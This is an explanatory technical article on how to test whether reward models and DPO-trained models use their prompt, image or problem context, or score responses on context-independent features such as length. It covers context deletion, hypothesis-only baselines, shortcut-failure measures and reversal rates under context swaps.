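# How to Test Whether Preference-Trained Models Use Their Context or Only Judge the Response

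## How a preference model can score well without reading the prompt

Preference training comes after a language model has learned from a large body of text and, usually, from demonstrations of good answers. An annotator, either a person or another model, gets a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices. Some then fit a *reward model*, which gives a numerical score to a response in a given context, and train the language model to write responses that score highly. Others train the language model directly on the choices.

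Either way, the choice should depend on the *context*, meaning everything the annotator ought to judge a response against: the prompt, and in some tasks a document, an image or a stated criterion. A page of dense terminology may suit a pharmacist but be useless to an eight-year-old. However, the standard training objective doesn't require a model to use the context. A model can do well on it with a *context-independent preference*, a preference between two responses that stays the same whatever the context is. For example, if annotators mostly chose the longer response, a model could do well by always preferring the longer one. We can see why by writing out the objective.

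### The Bradley-Terry loss and direct preference optimization

Each item of preference data is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ containing a context $x$ (the prompt), the response $y_w$ the annotator chose, and the response $y_l$ the annotator rejected. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the network's joint representation of the prompt and response into one number, $r(x,y)$. The network therefore receives the prompt, but the prompt may not affect the preference.

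To get from scores to choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and whose original use, as Sun, Shen and Ton recount in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), was close to ranking sports teams. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

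The difference inside the brackets is the *reward gap*, and its sign tells us which response the model prefers. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A gap of 0 means the model treats either response as equally likely to be preferred, which gives a loss of 0.69. The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 in favour of the chosen response, 0.05 for a gap of 3, and 1.31 for a gap of 1 in favour of the rejected response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training with this loss as the canonical way to train a reward model, and notes that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

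Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on preferences: earn high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best possible language model for a reward $r$ is then

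$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the gap. What remains is an *implicit reward*, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. With $s(x,y)$ as shorthand for this implicit reward, the loss becomes

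$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a log-ratio in place of the reward model's score, so an argument about what the loss permits applies to both methods.

### Why ignoring the prompt need not cost anything

The argument depends on preference data being sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast it with data from chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. In the arena data they cite, 130 models took part in more than 26,000 comparisons each, on average. In reward modelling, a given prompt-response pair is typically compared only once, with one other response. Different items also nearly always contain different response pairs, because the space of possible responses is so much larger than any dataset. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *Information-Theoretic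 Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the loss falls as long as the reward gap within each pair widens, which can happen even if the reward model considers only the responses.

In the extreme case, every response in the dataset occurs with exactly one prompt. Given any reward model $r$, we can then define a scorer $b(y) = r(x_y, y)$, where $x_y$ is the prompt that occurs with $y$. This scorer takes no prompt as input but has exactly the same training loss as $r$, so training loss can't distinguish the two.

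As defined here, $b$ is a lookup table and would be useless on new responses. Other response-only scorers do carry over to new data, so accuracy on held-out data does not always expose them. The simplest one, given in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), is a reward model that counts tokens. If 80% of the winning responses are longer, it gets 80% accuracy, and about 80% on a held-out set from the same source. *RRM* also notes that in ordinary preference data both responses are on topic for their prompt, so training never pairs a response with a prompt it fails to answer.

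Liu and colleagues model a preference as depending on a contextual signal $S$ (how well one response meets the needs of the prompt compared with the other) and an artifact $A$ (anything that depends only on the responses, such as length or formatting). They prove that if $S$ and $A$ are perfectly correlated in the data, a model can shift weight from one to the other without changing any prediction, so the data can't be used to determine whether the artifact plays a causal role. They acknowledge that perfect correlation is an extreme assumption. With a weaker correlation, the data contains some evidence, though possibly not much.

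A preference model can also do without the prompt by guessing it from the response. An answer that opens with dosages and contraindications, for example, probably wasn't written for a child. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. They then had a language model rewrite good responses, keeping the facts and altering the style. In up to 87.7% of cases, the original response gave a better reconstruction of its prompt than the rewrite did. This is only indirect evidence that responses carry information about what the user wanted, because the comparison doesn't measure how accurately the prompt can be recovered. The same decoder was near chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, so annotators evidently weren't choosing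 responses by how well they matched the prompt's topic.

What would force a reward model to use the context? Put the same two responses under two prompts, with opposite labels. A scorer that takes only the responses as input must give the same gap $\Delta$ both times, and its combined loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta) \;\ge\; 2\log 2,$$

with equality at $\Delta = 0$. It can't beat a coin toss on those items, whatever it has learned. So the loss is perfectly able to punish context-independent preferences when the data contains such items. Ordinary preference data mostly doesn't.

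Ordinary data can even favor a model that ignores the prompt. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe a population of medical experts and untrained users who write their own prompts and judge the replies. Experts tend to ask niche questions, which draw replies full of jargon, and they also tend to like such replies. Most of the votes on jargon therefore come from people who want it. A reward model could learn to prefer jargon whatever the prompt, and very few training examples would contradict that rule.

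### Splitting the score

It helps to write the score as a sum of three terms:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y).$$

Here $a(x)$ depends only on the context, $b(y)$ only on the response, and $c(x,y)$ on the two in combination. The reward gap between two responses in the same context is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \big[b(y_1) - b(y_2)\big] + \big[c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2)\big].$$

The term $a(x)$ cancels because it raises or lowers the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one wins. This is a well-known property of Bradley-Terry models. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal language model. The difference in $b$ is the part of the preference that doesn't depend on the context, so only $c$ can make the preference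 change with the context.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a natural example of a $c$ term. A summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the reward for conciseness peaks at a different point for each task. No sum of a score for the task and a score for the response can reproduce that. They think the prompt's effects are rarely just additive, which seems right, since purely additive effects would make the same response best for every prompt.

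The formula doesn't determine the three terms uniquely, since one could set $a$ and $b$ to zero and put the entire score into $c$. Making them unique requires a convention, for instance that $c$ averages to zero over contexts for each response and over responses for each context. This is easy to do with a small table of scores but much harder with a real reward model, where one has to decide which contexts to average over. Estimating a *prompt-free reward* (the part that depends only on the response) therefore requires a separate method.

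### Four scores

Suppose a child and a specialist ask the same underlying question in separate prompts. Response A answers it briefly and plainly, while response B answers it at length and in technical terms. A preference model should favour A for the child's prompt and B for the specialist's. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes a similar example. It pairs a terse, formal definition of armed robbery with a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a prompt about a community safety workshop for teenagers.

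Now imagine a reward model with these (invented) scores:

| Context | A (short, plain) | B (long, technical) | Gap, B minus A | Response that should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's question | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Specialist's question | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | B |

When the prompt changes, A's score drops by 1.5 and B's by 0.5. B scores higher with both prompts, although it is the wrong answer for the child. Someone who checked only whether the scores change would miss this error and conclude that the model takes the prompt into account.

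Under the convention above, $a(x)$ adds 0.5 to the scores of both responses in the child's context and subtracts 0.5 from both in the specialist's. Across the two contexts, A averages 1.25 and B averages 2.75, so $b$ is 1.5 higher for B. The remaining term, $c$, shifts the gap by 0.5, toward A for the child and toward B for the specialist. This reward model therefore uses the context and adjusts in the right direction both times, but the adjustment is too small. For A to win in the child's context, $c$ would have to shift the gap by more than 1.5.

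If the dataset contains this pair only under the specialist's question, the loss on that item is 0.13 and the reward model looks excellent. If it contains both items, correctly labeled, the average loss is 0.72, slightly worse than that of a model that gives every response the same score.

Real scores vary considerably with the prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the fraction of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. For six open reward models on one set of rated responses, the fraction was 0.34 to 0.64, while for the human ratings of those responses it was about zero. Some of the variation between prompts in the models' scores comes from $b(y)$ rather than $a(x)$, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the scores still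 clustered substantially by original prompt.

$a(x)$ is still useful for comparing scores across prompts, which a developer has to do to keep the best 30% of responses from a large pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. On the rating set HelpSteer, the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But $a(x)$ is irrelevant to which of two responses to the same prompt is better, so a test of that judgment has to measure the gap between their scores.

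### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who say that a model "ignores the prompt" may mean that the labels in its training data can be predicted without the context, that the reward model ignores the context, or that the generator, the language model that writes the responses, ignores it. If one of these claims is true, it doesn't follow that the others are.

In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited EmoPrefer, a dataset in which annotators chose between two descriptions of the emotions in a video clip. A logistic regression that received only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the systems that wrote them scored 65.8 on a weighted accuracy measure (F1). A fine-tuned judge with seven billion parameters and access to the text, video and audio scored 66.8. The annotators may still have watched the clips carefully, because if one system writes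 more accurate descriptions, its name will predict which description they choose.

A model trained on such data doesn't necessarily take the shortcut. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise supports a hypothesis, models did surprisingly well on the hypothesis alone, and many people concluded that models given both sentences must be relying on shortcuts too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 600 examples that a simple model could already get right, mostly through such shortcuts, and edited the context so that the correct answer changed. A model trained on full inputs mostly used the context, getting 75% to 90% right in seven of the eight kinds of edit and 42% in the other, where a neutral example became an entailment.

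The title of their paper is too sweeping, however, because they tested only one model family on two datasets. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran an automated version of the test on ten datasets across four tasks and found that reliance on the shortcut depends mainly on the data. GPT-3 became less attentive to the context as the number of worked examples in its prompt grew, although its accuracy increased.

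So one has to test the reward model itself, and sometimes it does badly. On the EmoPrefer pairs where the annotator preferred the output of the system with the worse overall record, Yang and colleagues' trained judges chose the other system's output 63% to 80% of the time. Some of those labels are probably wrong, since each came from a single annotator, but random guessing would still have matched them more often than the judges did.

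The generator is a further step away. Look again at the formula for the optimal language model, and suppose the reward is purely $b(y)$. The odds of writing B rather than A become

$$\frac{\pi_r(B \mid x)}{\pi_r(A \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{b(B)-b(A)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The reward multiplies the odds by the same factor in every context, but the reference model's odds still depend on the context. A generator can therefore still use the prompt after training on a reward that doesn't depend on it. How much the prompt still affects its answers depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reference model is nine times as likely to give the child the plain answer as the technical one, and the technical answer's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the plain answer is still about three times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the technical answer becomes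 more than two thousand times as likely.

The same holds for DPO, where the implicit reward and the generator are the same network. The implicit reward measures only how far the generator has moved from the reference model, and that movement can be identical in every context while the generator's output still varies with the prompt. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on preferences about images got a similar benchmark score when all the images were deleted from the preference data, but the model could still have been using what it had learned about images before preference training.

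## Withholding the context from a reward model

The simplest way to test whether a reward model needs its context is to remove the context and measure how much accuracy drops. A researcher can apply this *context deletion* to the training data and train a new model on what remains, or train a model as usual and delete the context only in testing. Training and testing can each include or omit the context, so there are four combinations.

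Keeping the context in both training and testing gives the ordinary accuracy. Deleting it from both measures how well the responses alone predict the labels, which is a property of the dataset. Deleting it only in testing measures how well a normally trained model performs without it. Deleting it only in training shows whether adding the context at test time helps or hurts a model that learned its preferences from the responses alone.

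The test is easy to run, but people have long disagreed about how to interpret the results. The disagreement began in natural language inference, where the test became popular in 2018.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

The labels in natural language inference are entailment, contradiction and neutral, and they shouldn't be predictable from the hypothesis alone. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested this by training a classifier on only the hypotheses in each of ten datasets. On six of them, the classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, which has about 550,000 pairs, it got 69% right, compared with 34% for that baseline. On another dataset it got 86.6% right, when the best published result for any model was 80.6%.

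That same year, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67% on SNLI with an even simpler classifier and worked out where the clues came from. Crowd workers had written three hypotheses for each photo caption, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For the false ones, many workers added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. For the true ones, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The word "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photos showed dogs.

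Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into Easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard items, which it got wrong. Three of the best models of the time, trained on both sentences, scored 92% to 93% on the Easy items and 69% to 73% on the Hard ones. The paper concludes that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis.

Srikanth and Rudinger consider this sort of conclusion hasty. They compare the classifier to a person who studies for a task from examples full of giveaways. The person has to rely on the giveaways if the premises are hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly when the premises are visible. Their experiment with edited premises supports this, since the model mostly did use the context. They recommend treating a strong hypothesis-only score only as a warning sign, which is now the usual view. *Auditing Failure Attribution*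 (2026), for example, takes it as established that such a score proves that a giveaway exists, but not that the model uses it.

The larger comparison by Elazar and colleagues shows that the hypothesis-only score can be badly misleading. On SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages, models trained on the questions alone scored as high as 98.5%. Yet models trained on both questions and passages changed their answer at least 97% of the time when the researchers substituted an unrelated passage. On the inference dataset MNLI, the best hypothesis-only model scored only 62%, but the models trained on the full input changed their answer in just 47% to 82% of cases. Ranking the two datasets by hypothesis-only score would therefore give the wrong order for how much the full models use their context.

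A low score is just as easy to overinterpret. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added one code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis. Neither word predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. A hypothesis-only classifier gains nothing from the code words, while a classifier that sees both sentences can get every item right without understanding either sentence. They found weaker patterns of this kind in the real data. Their hypothesis-only classifier got 70.1% on SNLI, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the Hard items. In one of these, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying. The classifier correctly answers "contradiction", apparently because children in similar training captions smile at cameras.

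The same applies to preference data. If a reward model trained without prompts does badly, the responses alone aren't enough to predict the labels. A reward model trained with prompts could still rely on only a keyword or two from each prompt.

### Multimodal reward models without their images

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran all four combinations on multimodal reward models, which score a response to a question about an image. To withhold context, they deleted the image and kept the question. They built their reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, by replacing its output layer with one that gives a score and training with the Bradley-Terry loss.

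They used three preference datasets. In VLFeedback (79,258 training instructions), GPT-4V judged four responses to each instruction. In POVID (16,336), the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted. In RLHF-V (5,265), people corrected the errors in a model's responses. The table gives the percent accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
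|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Without | Without | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| Without | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| With images | Without | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

Every question in these datasets is about an image, but a reward model that never received one does almost as well as the standard model. On RLHF-V, which has 400 test instructions, the difference is 1.5 points, or six pairs. This is clear evidence that the datasets do little to test whether a reward model uses the image.

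The bottom row concerns the standard reward models. A coin toss gets 50% here, so it's fairer to ask how much of the accuracy above chance survives:

$$\frac{a_{\text{without}} - c}{a_{\text{with}} - c},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy with or without the image and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applies this formula to models that answer questions about images, and there it matters a lot: two benchmarks with raw ratios of 0.83 and 0.85 came out at 0.27 and 0.66. It matters less for the reward models. When the images disappear in testing, they keep 88% of their above-chance accuracy on VLFeedback, 93% on RLHF-V and 98% on POVID.

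A difference in accuracy still doesn't show how many preferences changed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* points out, in a different setting, that such a difference equals gains minus losses, so large gains and large losses can nearly cancel. On VLFeedback, the standard model gets 12.9% of the pairs wrong with images and 17.5% wrong without them. Removing the images therefore changed its preference on between 4.6% and 30.4% of the pairs, depending on how much the errors overlap.

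Response length explains only a small part of how text-only models can identify the chosen response without the image. The chosen response is the longer one in 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 31.5% of POVID pairs, so always picking the longer response, or the shorter one for POVID, would be less than 70% accurate on each dataset. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the accuracy of the text-only models fell only slightly. In POVID, the inserted falsehoods often add description that is irrelevant to the question, and a model can learn to penalise such description without using the image to check whether it is true.

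These patterns don't carry over well to other data. Li and colleagues tested each standard reward model on the two datasets it hadn't trained on, and average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The POVID model was perfect on its own test set but got 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly below chance. POVID favours shorter responses and RLHF-V longer ones, which may be part of the reason. Differences in the amount of training data don't seem to explain the differences between models. The VLFeedback model averaged 79.3% on the other two datasets, and a version trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8%.

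However, datasets differ in many ways besides their textual shortcuts, such as who judged the responses and which models wrote them. A drop in accuracy from one dataset to another is therefore weak evidence that shortcuts caused it.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

To connect the fall to the shortcuts, Li and colleagues introduced a measure called *Shortcut-Failure Degradation*. It works as follows:

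1. Train a standard reward model on one dataset, with images.
2. Train a text-only reward model from the same initial weights on the same dataset, without images.
3. Run the text-only model on the test set of a different dataset. Put the pairs it gets right in a shortcut-success subset and the pairs it gets wrong in a shortcut-fail subset.
4. Measure the standard model's accuracy on each subset, with images, and subtract:

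$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}_{\text{success}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{fail}}.$$

This resembles the Easy and Hard split from natural language inference, applied to unfamiliar data. If the standard model's errors were unrelated to the text-only model's errors, the result would be zero. Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, it ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points, with a mean of 39.5. The standard models therefore tend to make errors on the same pairs as models given no image.

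Li and colleagues take this to mean that textual shortcuts dominate the standard models' scores. But the shortcut-fail subset could also contain the pairs that are harder or mislabelled, and then any model would do worse on it. For example, if 10% of a test set's labels are wrong, a text-only model that picks the better response 80% of the time, whether or not the label is right, would agree with the label on 74% of the pairs. A flawless reward model, which always uses the image and always picks the better response, would agree with the label on 97% of those pairs. The other 26% of pairs contain most of the wrong labels, so the flawless model would agree with the label on only 69% of them. Its Shortcut-Failure Degradation would be 28 points even though it takes no shortcuts.

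Pairs of nearly equal responses push the measure in the same direction, because every model does poorly on them. Some use of the text is also legitimate. For example, a response that contradicts itself is probably worse whatever the picture shows, and both models could learn this.

I doubt wrong labels account for everything, though. More than a third of the labels would have to be wrong to reach 57.5 points in the example above.

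A cleaner way to get pairs on which the shortcut fails is to make them by hand, as Srikanth and Rudinger did by editing premises. One of them edited the premises, and the other labelled the results without knowing the old or intended answer. Their agreement was substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.78 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A simple word-counting model given both sentences scored only 16% and 24% on the two halves of the set, which confirms that the shortcuts lead to wrong answers there. Making pairs by hand takes much more work than running a text-only model, but failures on them are much harder to blame on bad labels.

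### Giving more weight to pairs the text can't settle

Li and colleagues also turned the diagnosis into a training method. They train a standard model and a text-only model side by side and use the text-only model's failures to decide how much each pair should count. Let $\ell$ be the standard model's loss on a pair and $\ell_t$ the text-only model's loss on the same pair. The weight, which they call the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient, and the new training loss are

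$$w = \frac{\ell_t}{\ell + \ell_t}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sa}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,w\,\ell\,].$$

The optimiser treats $w$ as a constant, so $w$ acts only as a weight. The developer can discard the text-only model after training, so scoring a response takes no extra compute.

Suppose the standard model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, for a loss of 0.31. If the text-only model scores it 3 points above, its loss is 0.05 and the pair gets a weight of 0.13. If the text-only model scores it 1 point below, its loss is 1.31 and the weight is 0.81. The pair therefore counts six times as much when the text-only model ranks it wrongly.

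If a label is wrong, both models will often have a high loss on it, and having the standard model's loss in the denominator then keeps the weight near 0.5. The largest weights go to pairs that the text-only model gets wrong and the standard model gets right, where the image is most likely to matter. Li and colleagues give an information-theoretic version. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of the uncertainty about the label, given the text, that the image removes. If the two losses approximate the remaining uncertainty with and without the image, the weight is about $1/(2-\rho)$, which rises from 0.5 when the image removes none of the uncertainty to 1 when it removes all of it.

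With this loss, average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. Accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, as one would expect, since the shortcuts work there. Smaller versions with two and four billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

Shortcut-Failure Degradation also fell in all six combinations. This helps address the concern that hard and mislabelled pairs explain the original gap. Changing the training method doesn't correct the labels, so at least some of the gap must have come from how the standard models learned to judge.

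The improvement carried over to choosing responses. In *best-of-N* selection, a generator writes $N$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Li and colleagues did this with 64 responses on three benchmarks and had GPT-4o grade the selected responses. The reweighted models did better than the standard ones in all nine combinations of training set and benchmark. In one case, selecting with the standard RLHF-V model lowered the generator's score on the benchmark MM-Vet from 43.4 to 39.9, while selecting with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

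### Mathematical solutions without their problems

An image is only part of the context. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the entire question from the input of reward models for mathematics, where the context is a problem and the response is a worked solution. These models are trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect, rather than on pairs, and their score estimates the probability that the solution is correct. Outcome reward models score the whole solution. Process reward models score every step, and Xu and colleagues used the last step's score.

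The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each problem, altered the input and measured how much the reward model's score changed. Removing the problem generally changed the score least. Removing half of the solution steps changed it more, especially when the last half was removed, and leaving only the final answer changed it the most of all the deletions. When the researchers kept the solution intact, substituting a problem from another solution changed the score more than removing the problem did. Replacing the numbers in the original problem with random ones changed it even more, particularly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

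The size of these movements is hard to interpret because part of each may be a shift in $a(x)$, which doesn't affect which solution wins. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared the rankings of 4 to 32 solutions to the same problem before and after each change. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Removing the problem gave the highest correlation for every number of solutions, and this correlation rose as the number of solutions increased. Removing the first half of the steps gave a much lower correlation, and mismatched problems also noticeably changed the ranking.

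They then used the altered scores for best-of-N selection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks. The Skywork models, both process reward models, selected from 16 solutions by a strong 7-billion-parameter generator. The Llama reward models selected from 8 solutions by a weak 1-billion-parameter generator.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome | Llama process |
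|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Problem and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Problem removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Problem from another item | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

(Two Skywork 7B averages, for the last half of the steps and for the mismatched problem, differ from the published ones, which don't match the benchmark scores they summarise.)

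The Llama columns are more informative than the Skywork columns because the Skywork reward models add only two or three points, and individual results vary by about as much. With 8 solutions, removing the problem even raised the smaller Skywork model's score on one benchmark from 84.6 to 86.4. The Llama reward models add 8 to 10 points, and they keep 71% and 76% of that gain without the problem but none of it with the wrong problem.

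Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the role of understanding the problem is overstated. I think the evidence supports the first claim much better than the second. Removing the problem may not remove much information, because a worked solution usually includes the relevant numbers and the goal, and a model can often reconstruct the problem from these. A model can also catch an arithmetic mistake without knowing the problem.

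The results with mismatched problems suggest that the reward models use the problem when they have it. In this test, each solution is paired with a problem it wasn't written for, so it is a wrong answer. A reward model that properly checked solutions against the problem would score them all near zero, and picking the highest score would be close to picking at random. That would leave the weak generator at about 24.8%, and the Llama reward models left it at 24.0% and 23.2%. Changing the numbers in a problem is a similar test. The old solution is usually wrong for the new problem, so its score should drop if the model uses the problem and stay the same if the model ignores it.

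Random numbers changed the scores more than an entirely unrelated problem did, which is a little odd because the solution is wrong in both cases. Perhaps the smaller Skywork reward model compares the numbers when the problem looks like the right one and partly ignores the problem when it doesn't. That would fit its best-of-N result, where it kept about half of its small gain despite the mismatch, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

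### A missing context is also an unfamiliar input

A reward model that has always received a prompt in training may behave strangely without one. Elazar and colleagues reject this kind of test because, whether or not the model's answer changes when part of the input is removed, we can't tell if the result reflects its use of the context or its reaction to an input unlike anything in its training data. Training a new model without the context avoids this problem, but then the test examines the new model rather than the original.

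Small irregularities in the input can have large effects on reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much higher a response scores with its own prompt than with randomly chosen ones. For most of the models they tested, the advantage was more than three standard deviations of the ordinary scores. When they removed the end-of-text marker, which carries no information about the prompt or the response, the advantage shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five main models that use such a marker. So if scores change when the whole prompt is removed, the lost information may not be the cause. They acknowledge the same problem with their test that replaces every prompt with one fixed instruction.

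A drop in accuracy is easier to interpret when the model has also been trained without the context. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that judges responses by a written principle it is given. Removing the principles from both training and testing made the model significantly less accurate. The retrained model was tested on the same kind of input it was trained on, so it most likely did worse because it lacked information it needed.

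If accuracy hardly changes, however, the model may still be using the context when it has one. For example, a reward model might score the plain answer higher for the child from the previous section, and the technical answer higher for the specialist and when there is no prompt. This model ranks the answers correctly whenever it has the prompt. If 90% of the test prompts come from specialists, deleting the prompts lowers its accuracy by only 10 points. If all of them do, its accuracy doesn't change.

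Supplying a different prompt at least keeps the input in a familiar form. For five open reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 88% to 99% of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four random ones, where chance would give 20%. When they replaced every response with one stock reply, the original prompt scored highest only about 20% of the time, so the result isn't due to some prompts raising the score of any response. The models' scores clearly depend on whether a response belongs to its prompt. But a model can be very good at detecting mismatches and still always give the higher score to the longer of two relevant answers.

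## Changing the context so that the preferred response should change

A *context swap* tests whether a reward model's choice between two relevant responses depends on the context. The researcher keeps both responses fixed, replaces the context with one in which the other response is better, and records whether the difference between their rewards changes sign.

### The reversal rate

Suppose $y_1$ is the better response in context $x$ and $y_2$ is the better one in context $x'$. Let $\Delta(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ be the reward gap. For $N$ such pairs, the *reversal rate* is the fraction that the reward model orders correctly in both contexts:

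$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\Delta_i(x_i) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \Delta_i(x_i') < 0\big].$$

Ignoring exact ties, a pair can fail in two ways. On a fraction $F$ of pairs, the model prefers the same response both times, so it is right once and wrong once. On a fraction $W$, it changes its preference in the wrong direction and is wrong twice. Accuracy over all the items is then $A = R + F/2$, and because the three fractions sum to one,

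$$R - W = 2A - 1.$$

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a fixed preference from noise. A reward model that always prefers the same response in a pair, whatever the context, gets 50% of the items right and has a reversal rate of 0. A model that guesses at random on each item also gets 50% right, but its reversal rate is 25%. An accuracy of 70% is compatible with any reversal rate from 40% to 70%.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar measure for personalized reward models, where the context includes earlier comparisons with the preferred response marked. The test swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of those comparisons without changing any of the text. It keeps a swap only if the dataset's preference rules then imply the opposite choice for the new pair. The *flip rate* is the fraction of preferences that change among the items the model got right before the swap.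 A model that gets 70% of items right and then flips on 40% of those has a reversal rate of 28%.

A reward model can use the context and still fail to reverse its preference. Let $u$ be the average of the two gaps and $v$ half their difference, so that $\Delta(x) = u + v$ and $\Delta(x') = u - v$. The preference that stays the same in both contexts is $u$, and the adjustment to the context is $v$. The order reverses correctly only if $v > |u|$. In the earlier example of the child and the specialist, with the plain answer as $y_1$, $u$ is −1.5 and $v$ is 0.5. That reward model adjusts to the context but fails the test, as would a model with $v = 0$. Reporting $v$ along with the reversal rate distinguishes the two cases.

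### Random prompts

The easiest replacement is a prompt drawn at random from the same dataset. Mao and colleagues tried this with QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model that scored well on common benchmarks, and two of the datasets used to train it. They calculated the reward gap for each pair of responses under its original prompt and then under randomly sampled ones. The gaps stayed centred near their original values, and they concluded that the gap depends mostly on the responses.

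If the question is about tax law and both answers are about baking bread, neither answer is useful, so it is less clear that the reward model made a mistake. One judge might call that a tie, while another might prefer the answer with fewer false statements about bread. Without a correct order, a tester can't compute a reversal rate. Xu and colleagues' mismatched maths problems have the same drawback.

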